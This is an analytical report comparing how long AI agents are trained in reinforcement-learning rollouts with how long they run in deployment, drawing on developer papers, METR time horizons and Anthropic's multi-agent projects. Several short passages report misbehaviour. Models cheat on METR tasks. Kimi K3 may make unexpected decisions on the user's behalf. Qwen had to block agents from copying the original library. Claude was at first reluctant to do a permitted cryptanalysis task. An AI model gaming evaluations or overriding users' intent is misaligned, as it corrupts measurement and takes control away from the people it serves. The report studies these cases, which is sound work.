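Two other Chinese developers disclose details that are harder to convert into an episode length. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu, describes asynchronous training on search, command-line and software tasks, with over 10,000 training environments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes different context windows and length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek also trained this model on sequences of a million tokens, but it did so in pretraining, where a model learns to predict existing text, so this isn't evidence that any reinforcement-learning rollout was that long.

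DeepSeek and Moonshot each train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then use them as teachers for the model they release, which makes it less clear whose episodes to count. In Moonshot's version, the released model generates its own rollouts, and a teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The task's final outcome doesn't determine the credit in this stage. If the released model has learned to take actions whose benefits come much later, it may have learned this from teachers whose own training episodes were long enough to reward those actions.

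The table below lists the main disclosures. If a cell is empty, the developer may still have published a figure elsewhere.

| Date | Model and source | Tasks | Tokens or turns allowed | Time on the clock | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Math | 1,024 tokens | | 64 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Math, code and other reasoning | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | | 16 |
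| Oct 2025 | Seed-OSS-36B, in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* | Web research, software | 32,768 tokens at once, 327,680 in total | | |
| Nov 2025 | *INTELLECT-3* | Reasoning, web research, software | 65,536 tokens; 200 turns on software | About 200 minutes at most (implied) | 16 |
| Feb 2026 | KLong, from Liu and colleagues | Reproducing research papers | | Limits of 2, 4 and 6 hours | |
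| Mar 2026 | *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) | Software | No limit given in the main text | | Fixed number, not given in the main text |
| Apr 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super, from NVIDIA | 37 datasets, including software | | | About 1.2 million rollouts in total |
| May 2026 | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Reasoning, software, other agent tasks | 192,000 tokens | Seconds to hours | |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3, from codepointer | General, agent and coding tasks | 1 million tokens | | |
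| Sep 2026 | *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) | Tasks in simulated apps | About 32,000 tokens | | 32 |
| Oct 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Mixed | 80,000 tokens, later 128,000 | | 16 |
| Oct 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | Agent tasks | 196,608 tokens | | 16 |
| Nov 2026 | *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* | Software, tool use, documents and others | 262,144 tokens | | |

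Alibaba's Qwen team has also trained with rollouts that last for hours, which the next section covers.

Several developers still use 16 rollouts per task, as DeepSeek did for R1, even though their rollouts can now be two to three times as long. *Explore More, Drift Less* offers some evidence for keeping the number of rollouts per task high. Its model scored 16.4 points lower when trained with 8 rollouts per task instead of 32. However, training with 8 also meant a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from having fewer rollouts per task.

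### Why most rollouts are shorter than the limit

*Explore More, Drift Less* reports both the limit on rollout length and the average. The agent's rollouts averaged 10,979 tokens over 42.5 turns, about a third of the limit, and only 0.18% reached the limit. They became shorter as training went on. If the ratio were similar for Kimi K3, its average would be around 330,000 tokens, but that is a guess, because the ratio depends heavily on the tasks.

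Many developers deliberately discourage long rollouts. Moonshot gives each problem a token budget and a reward of −1 if the model exceeds it. It trains the versions that think less by gradually lowering that budget. MiniMax adds a reward that depends on

(time the rollout took) / (reference time for the task)

and falls as the ratio rises. This encourages the agent to run tools in parallel, among other things. In the tool-use run of *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, the agent loses 0.1 for each tool turn that starts after 200,000 tokens of context. The trainer also penalizes a turn in which the agent ignores a notice to wrap up. Both penalties begin 30% of the way through the run.

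These penalties save money and give users faster results. Because they also train the model to finish early, doubling a limit may do little to lengthen the average episode.

The token limits can be converted roughly into time by assuming that a model writes 50 tokens per second. At that speed, 65,536 tokens take 22 minutes, 262,144 take 87 minutes and a million take 5.6 hours. In agent work, the model spends less time writing because tools supply much of the text. If it writes a quarter of the new text, as in the bug repair, a million-token rollout involves about 1.4 hours of writing. Slow tools can add much more time, and compaction can let a rollout continue past the limit. Without slow tools or compaction, most of the limits in the table correspond to episodes of well under two hours.

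### Training in the tool that users run

Cursor has disclosed less about episode length than some other developers, but a lot about how closely its training resembled real use. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's training sessions use the same tools and harness as the deployed model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says this is meant to minimize the mismatch between training and use. A model trained with a different search tool, for example, might learn habits that work badly in the product.

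To copy its product for training, Cursor gives each rollout its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. The machines run on the same platform as Cursor's cloud agents. Some tools, such as semantic search, depend on outside services, so Cursor maintains a separate copy of its production backend for training. For tests during training, it uses a fixed version of the backend and the client software so that the model behaves as it would for a user.

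During training, Cursor can apply stricter checks to the model's tool commands than it does in the product, and it sometimes removes tools to make the model easier to steer.

Cursor also chose training problems to reflect what its users ask for, and built a benchmark called CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Its instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185–3,055 in public benchmarks. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, while Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, scored 36.0%. Cursor also gave the model additional pretraining on code, so the gain can't all come from training in the right harness.

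Composer 2's rollouts can be long. Cursor mentions tasks that might take hundreds of tool calls, and the self-summarization covered earlier lets the model continue after its context window fills. In the later stages of training, Cursor selected more tasks whose rollouts had many turns or a lot of reasoning, which probably raised the average length. But it also penalized length, using the formula

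C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q determine the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of x adds a smaller penalty than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5 (illustrative values), the first 10 units add 4.6 to the penalty, but another 10 after the first 100 add only 1.0. The penalty therefore gives the model a strong incentive to finish an easy request quickly and a weaker one to cut a long task short.

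Training in the same harness used in deployment doesn't make training episodes as long as deployed sessions. A user can interrupt the agent, correct it or give it more work the next day, whereas a training rollout ends with a score. Cursor tests separately how well the model handles interruptions. It lists longer problems as future work, and plans both better infrastructure and algorithms that can learn from more delayed results. These plans suggest Cursor did not consider its existing methods sufficient for tasks that take a human many hours.

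Other developers train with a variety of harnesses instead. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with different harness configurations for different groups of tasks, and its system can imitate several coding products, including Claude Code and Codex. MiniMax has used its training system with hundreds of harnesses. Unlike Cursor, a company that releases a model for others to build on does not know which harness its users will run.

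### Trained on long tasks, or observed working for hours

Developers' announcements often mention very long runs, but these are usually runs of the finished model rather than training episodes. The release post for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes a single 48-hour run in which the model designed a small chip and verified it in simulation, and tests in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up GPU programs. The post also mentions that training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks, but does not give their length.

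At 50 tokens per second, the model could write a million tokens in 5.6 hours. The chip run lasted 48 hours, so the model must have spent most of the time waiting for tools, gone well past the million-token length used in training, or generated text more slowly. In any of these cases, the run doesn't show that Moonshot trained on two-day tasks.

In the post's list of limitations, Moonshot warns that the emphasis on long tasks in training may lead K3 to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot recommends giving the model explicit limits. One plausible explanation is that nobody answers questions during a long training rollout, so an agent that makes its own decisions finishes more tasks than one that stops to ask.

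In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across multiple context windows by using compaction. This would be true even if each training rollout filled two context windows in under an hour. OpenAI also reported that the model had worked for more than 24 hours on some internal tasks, but that was in evaluations. Similarly, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months earlier, it said it had observed the model staying focused for more than 30 hours. Neither figure is the length of a training episode.

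### How fast the limits are growing

The growth rate depends heavily on which models one compares:

| Comparison | Change in token limit | Months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 | 65,536 to 1 million | 18 | 6.2 times |
| Moonshot in January 2025 to Moonshot in July 2026 | 128,000 to 1 million | 18 | 3.9 times |
| INTELLECT-3 to Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 65,536 to 196,608 | 11 | 3.3 times |
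| DeepSeek-R1 to Nemotron 3.5 Super | 65,536 to 128,000 | 21 | 1.5 times |

The longest limits have grown about fourfold a year, judging by Moonshot's models, which provide the best comparison because the developer is the same at both dates. Other developers' limits have probably grown more slowly, perhaps two- or threefold a year. Growth would be about 17-fold a year if measured from DeepSeekMath, but much of that came from the one-time change from short answers to long reasoning.

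In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the length of answers to benchmark questions was growing about fivefold a year for reasoning models and about 2.2-fold for other models. These figures are averages rather than limits, and the answers did not involve long sequences of tool calls. The fivefold rate is similar to the growth in Moonshot's limits, but this may be a coincidence.

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize used the same rate to forecast that rollouts on the hardest tasks would average 500,000 tokens by August 2026. No token limit in the table from after that date is above 262,144, and an average can't exceed the limit unless compaction extends the rollout. Kimi K3, from a month earlier, could have reached 500,000 on its hardest tasks. The forecast was therefore probably too high for most open developers, but it may have been right for the leading companies, whose tasks Mechanize had in mind.

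The table covers the leading companies poorly, because developers that release their models openly also tend to publish more about training. If the leading companies use longer rollouts, the table understates the length of the longest episodes. It overstates the length of episodes in ordinary training, because it mostly contains limits rather than averages, and a paper about long tasks is more likely to report its length in detail. KLong's six-hour limit, for instance, was the subject of the research and applied only to the last stage of training on one kind of task.

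## A training run with rollouts lasting hours: Alibaba's Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team has published detailed measurements of how long its rollouts take. In *QWENGYRE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe using their training system, QwenGyre, to train two models on tasks that usually take an agent hours.

### Building a library from a description

The task comes from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on 104 Python libraries. The agent starts with an empty folder and a specification averaging about 18,800 tokens, and has to write the whole library without seeing any tests. The benchmark then runs the original library's tests, and the score is the average share that pass. The best agent in the original paper scored 40.2%.

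The Qwen team built its own training tasks of this kind. Another model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scored each result using independently written tests. The agent worked in an unmodified version of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding harness. Wang and colleagues point out that the best harnesses are closed and change quickly, so a model trained in an imitation would be deployed in a different harness. QwenGyre instead puts a proxy between the harness and the model. The proxy passes on every model call and records the exact tokens, along with the probability the model gave to each token it wrote.

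Unlike Moonshot's setup for Kimi K3, QwenGyre has no general way to pause a rollout and resume it later. If a model call goes unanswered, Claude Code may stall or time out, and the rollout fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's decisions. Some GPUs therefore have to keep serving the model until the last rollout ends.

### How an update can take less time than a rollout

With a 122-billion-parameter model, rollouts took 1.93 hours on average. The slowest of the 16 rollouts in each group took 2.96 hours on average, and in 9.51% of groups it took four hours or more. Each update used 32 groups, or 512 rollouts, totaling about 990 hours of agent time. Yet the first 12 updates took 16.12 hours altogether, or about 1 hour and 20 minutes each.

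An update can take less time than an average rollout because the system runs rollouts for several updates at once. It makes updates in bursts of three. When a burst begins, 112 groups are running or waiting to start, and up to 1,152 rollouts can run at the same time. The trainer uses the first 96 groups to finish, 32 for each update. It then sends the new weights to the rollout GPUs, and the system adds 96 new groups. The remaining 16 groups continue into the next burst, so the slowest ones don't hold up training. A burst of three updates took about four hours on average, roughly twice as long as an average rollout.

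The average staleness was 1.5 updates, well below the 5 to 8 that other developers have found tolerable for larger models. The average measures staleness from when a group joins the queue, and doesn't reflect that different versions of the model may have written different parts of a rollout.

### The elastic scheduler

QwenGyre also saves time by moving GPUs between rollouts and training. For the smaller model, the team divided 32 nodes (servers with several GPUs each) into eight cells of four. Each cell can serve up to 144 rollouts or help with training.

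All eight cells begin by serving rollouts. A cell can switch to training once enough finished groups are ready and the remaining cells have room for every unfinished rollout, including those still waiting to start. Each cell has room for 144 rollouts, so the first to switch must wait until 1,008 (7 × 144) remain, the second until 864, and so on. The eighth could switch only when none remained, and it never trained during the period the researchers plotted.

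When a cell switches to training, the proxy sends its model calls to other cells. It can also move the key-value cache so that the new cell doesn't have to reprocess long conversations. Claude Code and its tools keep running during the switch. Switching to training takes 8.5 seconds on average and switching back takes 3.5 seconds, which is negligible compared with rollouts that last hours. The first cell to switch starts training on finished groups before the batch is complete, and later cells copy its weights and join the training.

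Wang and colleagues compared QwenGyre with two simpler arrangements, Async and Colocate, that had the same hardware and average staleness. In Async, half of the nodes always serve rollouts and half always train. In Colocate, all nodes switch between the two tasks together, so training can't start until the last rollout has finished. The first 12 updates took 16.12 hours with QwenGyre, 23.23 with Colocate and 25.08 with Async. Training scores were similar for all three, so the faster system didn't appear to learn less from each update.

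Changing the fixed split in Async didn't solve the problem. With 24 nodes for rollouts and 8 for training, the same 12 updates took 27.01 hours. Rollouts tend to finish in clusters, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each cluster, which delayed new rollouts. Starting training on finished groups before the batch was complete helped more, cutting Async's time to 22.18 hours. Using four cells of eight nodes instead of eight cells of four took only 2.2% longer.

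### At most five trajectories per rollout

In a long task, Claude Code compacts the conversation and hands some of the work to sub-agents, which have their own contexts. A single rollout can therefore produce many separate transcripts, which Wang and colleagues call trajectories. In one rollout they examined, 636 model calls produced ten:

- two in which the main agent worked on the task
- one in which the main agent wrote a summary
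- six in which sub-agents worked on the task
- one in which a sub-agent wrote a summary.

Trajectories often begin with the same text. The ten in this example contained 1,347 different messages, but writing out each trajectory in full would take 1,716. Training on the repeated messages would be wasteful and would give extra weight to actions that appear in several trajectories.

QwenGyre selects at most five trajectories per rollout, in the order of the list above. In the example, it would choose all three from the main agent and two of the six in which sub-agents worked on the task. Within each category, it is more likely to choose trajectories that contain more text not already included in its selection. Each token counts only once, and each rollout has the same total weight, so an agent can't increase its influence on the update by delegating more.

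In a 42-update test, using only one trajectory from the main agent lowered training scores and made the updates more erratic. Using up to five gave about the same scores as using all of them and reduced training computation time by 25.2%.

The five selected trajectories all receive credit based on the rollout's final score, so the training episode is still the whole rollout. Sub-agent work outside those five gets no credit or blame.

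The trainer can also ignore a whole rollout if the model has changed too much since generating it. It calculates

s = exp(average of log ρ)

over the selected tokens, where ρ is the same probability ratio as in importance weighting. If a rollout scored above its group's average and s is over 1.005, the update ignores it. The same applies to a rollout that scored below average if s is under 0.995. These limits are much tighter than the 20% in the earlier GRPO example, but s is an average over many tokens, so it usually moves far less than the ratio for any one of them.

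### The larger run and its cost

The team also trained its flagship model, Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and, according to its model card, uses 95 billion of them for each token. Rollouts had about 700,000 tokens each. That figure probably counts repeated text only once, because hundreds of model calls that each included the specification would process many millions of tokens.

Rollouts also took longer than with the smaller model. In 61.1% of the groups with complete timing records, the slowest rollout took at least four hours. QwenGyre took 75.42 hours to make 48 updates, compared with 134.55 for Async and 91.47 for Colocate. It was 1.21 times as fast as Colocate, a smaller advantage than before, probably because many rollouts ended close to the time limit. That left little time for some cells to train while others were still serving rollouts.

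The batch size for this run is unclear. The paper gives 32 groups per update for this kind of task, but the larger model could run only 384 rollouts at once. Over 75.42 hours, that limit allows at most about 29,000 hours of agent time. If each update had used 512 rollouts, they could have averaged no more than 1.2 hours each, which seems too short given how many groups contained a rollout of four hours or more. If the average was three hours, there were at most about 200 rollouts per update.

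The run used 192 nodes. If each had eight GPUs, as in the Alibaba data-center design described in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud ditches Nvidia's interconnect in favor of Ethernet*, the run used 1,536 GPUs and took about 116,000 GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median rental prices for November 2026 of $1.60 per hour for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023 and $5.45 for newer ones. At those prices, the 48 updates would cost between $185,000 and $630,000, not counting sandboxes or the model that scored the results. Alibaba probably pays less for its own hardware.

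| | 122-billion-parameter model | 2.4-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 32 | 192 |
| Most rollouts running at once | 1,152 | 384 |
| Groups whose slowest rollout took 4 hours or more | 9.51% | 61.1% |
| Average time per update | 1.34 hours (first 12 updates) | 1.57 hours (48 updates) |
| GPU-hours per rollout, with eight GPUs per node | 0.7 | 12, if rollouts averaged 3 hours |
| Rental cost per rollout | $1 to $4 | $19 to $65 |

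The estimate for the larger model is well above the few dollars given earlier for a 500,000-token rollout. With 1,536 GPUs and at most 384 rollouts at once, there were at least four GPUs per running rollout, and these GPUs cost money even while the agent waited for its tools. A price per token can therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a long rollout if the developer can't fit many rollouts onto the same hardware.

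### When time runs out

QwenGyre has two time limits. The first covers the agent's work in the harness. When it expires, the system stops the agent and scores whatever is in its folder. The second covers the whole process, including scoring and any retries if the scorer fails. If it expires before there is a valid score, the system discards the rollout. With the smaller model, 6.25% of rollouts hit the first limit and 0.87% hit the second.

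Scoring unfinished work makes sense for this task because a library can be partly correct. Suppose every rollout in a group runs out of time, but some pass 20% of the tests and others pass 60%. If all unfinished rollouts scored zero, the group would provide no learning signal. With partial scores, training can reinforce the choices that led to more working code.

As with KLong's time limits, it also favors quick partial results over careful preparation that would have paid off after the deadline.

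The overall limit has a different effect, because a discarded rollout contributes nothing to training. For the larger model, the longest rollout hit this limit in 38.2% of groups, even though the team had given that model more time than the smaller one. If only one rollout in each of those groups hit the limit, 2.4% of all rollouts were lost. The actual share was probably higher, since timeouts are likely to cluster on the hardest tasks. Those are also the tasks where a developer would most want to see whether a slow approach eventually succeeds.

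The time limit for the larger model's rollouts was probably around four and a half hours. The paper's charts put all durations of 4.45 hours or more in one final group, and many rollouts ended near the limit. In this run, an action could not earn credit for a benefit that would have appeared after six hours.

Alibaba has shown the same model working for much longer. In demonstrations described in The Decoder's article on the Qwen3.8-Max release, it spent about 125 hours reproducing and improving on a research paper, and 16 days building a command-line tool. These are about 28 and 85 times as long as a 4.5-hour rollout. The tool project consisted of many separate requests, so the 125-hour run is the better comparison. The Decoder also reports that the model's training included "multi-day workflows", which could mean rollouts that ran for days, tasks that would take a human days, or simulated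 days.

### How much the model improved

Over the 48 updates, the larger model's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The score is an average over 104 libraries, so this rise is equivalent to about six libraries going from passing no tests to passing all of them, though it could also have come from small gains on many libraries.

The result shows that reinforcement learning on rollouts of several hours can improve a large model. It doesn't show that the rollouts had to be so long, because the Qwen team didn't train another copy on shorter tasks at the same cost. The team used its own tasks for training, but they closely resembled those in the benchmark, so the model may have learned a lot about building Python libraries and little about long projects in general.

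*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about generalizing from one benchmark. In that study, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to build libraries by imitating Qwen3.8-Max. Its score rose from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, but by only 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points on four other coding benchmarks. Its improved NL2Repo-Bench score was still below those the paper lists for GPT-5.6 Sol (56.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (75.3%).

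It is also unclear how much this run contributed to Qwen3.8-Max, the model that Alibaba released. Qwen reports that the model scored 55.9% on the benchmark, between the scores at the start and end of the run. For that test, Qwen blocked commands that could download the original library, so that an agent couldn't cheat by copying it.

Forty-eight updates are too few to show whether training would remain stable or how far the score could rise. In one of the experiments covered earlier, ordinary GRPO collapsed only after about 160 updates. Even with QwenGyre, 1,000 updates at the same speed would occupy all 192 nodes for 65 days.

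## How long agents run in deployment

Alibaba's rollouts mostly lasted two to four hours, which is a usable figure for training length. Deployment length is harder to measure because published figures describe different things. Some give the time a human would need for tasks that agents can complete, some count the hours agents spend on everyday work, and others come from showcase projects that lasted for days.

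### What agents can do on benchmarks

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted figures. The 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Recent growth has probably been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

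Cotra, who works at METR, describes how quickly one forecast went out of date. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks that long and the new model could complete most of the tasks in it.

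The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even more uncertain, and it depended on how METR scored cheating. METR estimated 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR warned on its website that the older suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues updated the suite in November 2026, adding tasks that would take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

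Other estimates for recent models rely on extrapolation. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, each five-point increase in the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

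TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that frontier models gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and 16.4 on OpenAI's own version. By the same rule of five points per doubling, those gains imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. This is consistent with Newsroom America's doubling time, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's measurements.

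Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that require judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

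Open-ended tasks also weaken the link between a task's difficulty and the length of a run. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such a task is never finished, and an agent can keep looking for improvements until its budget runs out, so the tester decides how long the run lasts.

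For tasks that have an end, a time horizon converts roughly into running time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. If agents are four times faster, they would need about three hours for a task at a 12-hour horizon and about nine hours for a task that takes a human 35 hours.

### Success on real work

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks assigned by its staff rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

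Naam argues that these results show benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, overestimates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. The AI Futures Project had expected some gap between benchmarks and real work, and has since updated its forecasts. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because benchmarks use tasks that can be tested automatically, and these tend to be more clear-cut than ordinary work.

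He also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The growth of the gap matters more than its size at any one time. With a doubling every four months, agents would make up a 33-fold difference in about 20 months, but if the doubling time on real work is much longer, the gap between real work and the benchmark will keep widening.

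Part of the difference in level probably comes from how people estimate human time. METR's times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the code, a correction of that size would reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam puts this effect at no more than tenfold. But a constant correction can't explain why growth would be slower.

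The better reply is that growth depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's published figures by treating each range as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The results are rough, as there are only two points for each month:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
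| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Time horizons on real work grew nearly as fast as METR's at 50% success, but barely grew at 80%. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence, since he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

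Failures unrelated to task length could explain why the 80% horizon lags. Suppose 15% of tasks fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent has to complete 94% of the others. To succeed on half, it has to complete only 59% of them. As models improve, the 50% horizon would then rise quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about such failures, but his adjustment is an estimate.

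OpenAI warns that the tasks its staff give agents may also have changed as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Success rates would understate the models' progress if researchers now assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and assign more of those.

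Naam is probably right that nobody should expect an agent with a 35-hour benchmark horizon to do a week of a researcher's work unsupervised. His claim about slow growth is weaker. It relies mainly on four months of data from one company, because Google has published figures for only one period, and it depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

### How many hours agents work at OpenAI

These success rates don't measure how long the agents ran, but the iXBT article gives some figures. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one workday, and the average per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays a day. The later figure is about 46 hours of agent time a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16.

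If four agents shared the 46 hours equally, each would work for about 11 hours a day. With 16 agents, each would work for just under three. If runs don't continue into the next day, these figures are upper limits on the average run length, because an agent that is busy for 11 hours may have completed 50 short requests.

Heavy spending is also mostly a sign of many agents running in parallel. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which cost about $170 at $40 per million. Even if input tokens tripled that cost, $23,000 would pay for more than 40 such agents.

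A long unattended run is only useful if the result can be trusted or is easy to check. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. This gives researchers a reason to keep many runs short, even when the agent could continue.

### Record runs

The longest runs come from projects that companies started to see how much their models could do. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a 30-hour run that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which Claude built an entire app similar to Slack without human help. Most of the longer projects since then have used teams of agents.

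Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours. It effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, the model worked in a multi-agent environment at a cost of roughly $100,000, and the humans mostly managed the project and checked computations. The 60 hours is therefore the length of the whole project, and any one agent may have worked for much less time.

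The same research included an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Claude was reluctant at first and the researchers kept encouraging it. After their last message, Claude worked for another three days and used one billion output tokens to reach the published attack.

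Three days without a human message is a long time for a deployed run, but one agent could not have written a billion tokens in that time. That would require nearly 3,900 tokens per second, or about 77 agents writing continuously at 50 tokens per second each.

The best-documented team projects are two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents, directed by one Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, completed the first in 11 days in September 2026. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that an earlier attempt stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared record of how the theorems depended on each other.

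Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and almost no human involvement. That run took 28.7 hours. Another iXBT article, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the agents organized themselves:

1. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with definitions and 47 minor results from the first project.
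2. In the first 10 minutes, a lead agent set up a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans and recording finished work. Each of the 999 helpers had its own virtual machine and its own copy of the project files.
3. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead agent then postponed 47 that looked too hard and assigned almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.
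4. The team returned to the harder statements. For the most difficult one, the lead agent assigned about 750 helpers, who divided it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and the final check took another 18 minutes.

The second project took about a ninth as long as the first. The newer model and the material from the first project must have helped, but so did dividing the work among many more agents. A project's length can therefore fall as models become more capable, and it is a poor measure of how long any one agent can keep working.

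Anthropic has also had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents to build a prototype operating system. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* says the agents began with an empty folder and worked for eight days without interruption. The system could start up on a laptop, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, it included storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

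### Where one run ends and another begins

These projects are hard to compare with a training episode because a deployed run doesn't always have a clear end, partly due to saved memory. In the first Fermat project, the shared record was stored outside any individual agent, so if an agent stopped, a new one could read the record and carry on. Each agent might run for an hour while the project continued for 11 days. That could count as one run or hundreds, depending on whether a run is defined by the agent or by the goal.

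Sub-agents create a similar problem. In the second Fermat project, 1,000 agents worked for up to 28.7 hours, for a total of up to 28,700 agent-hours. Dividing that total by a two-hour rollout would give a length gap of over 14,000, but this ratio is meaningless because the agents worked mostly in parallel. A better measure is the longest sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before. A helper at the tenth level of the task tree may have worked only briefly, but its task came from a plan another agent had made hours earlier.

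Some sessions also continue indefinitely. Suppose an agent monitors a training run for three weeks, and its harness calls the model once an hour. The session lasts 504 hours, about 250 times as long as a two-hour rollout, but it includes only 504 model calls, fewer than the 636 in one of the Qwen team's rollouts. A user can also give an agent new instructions every day in the same session, so that each new run begins with the earlier work still in its context.

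### Estimates of the length gap

With two to four hours as the length of a training episode, the length gap on the clock ranges from about 1 to about 130:

| What counts as the deployed run | Length | Length gap |
|---|---|---|
| A task at a 12-hour horizon, done four times as fast as a human | 3 hours | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| A full day's work by one of four agents at OpenAI | 11 hours | 3 to 6 |
| The second Fermat project | 28.7 hours | 7 to 14 |
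| Claude building an app in 2025 | 30 hours | 8 to 15 |
| The AES attack, after the last human message | 72 hours | 18 to 36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max reproducing a research paper | 125 hours | 31 to 63 |
| The first Fermat project | 11 days | 66 to 132 |

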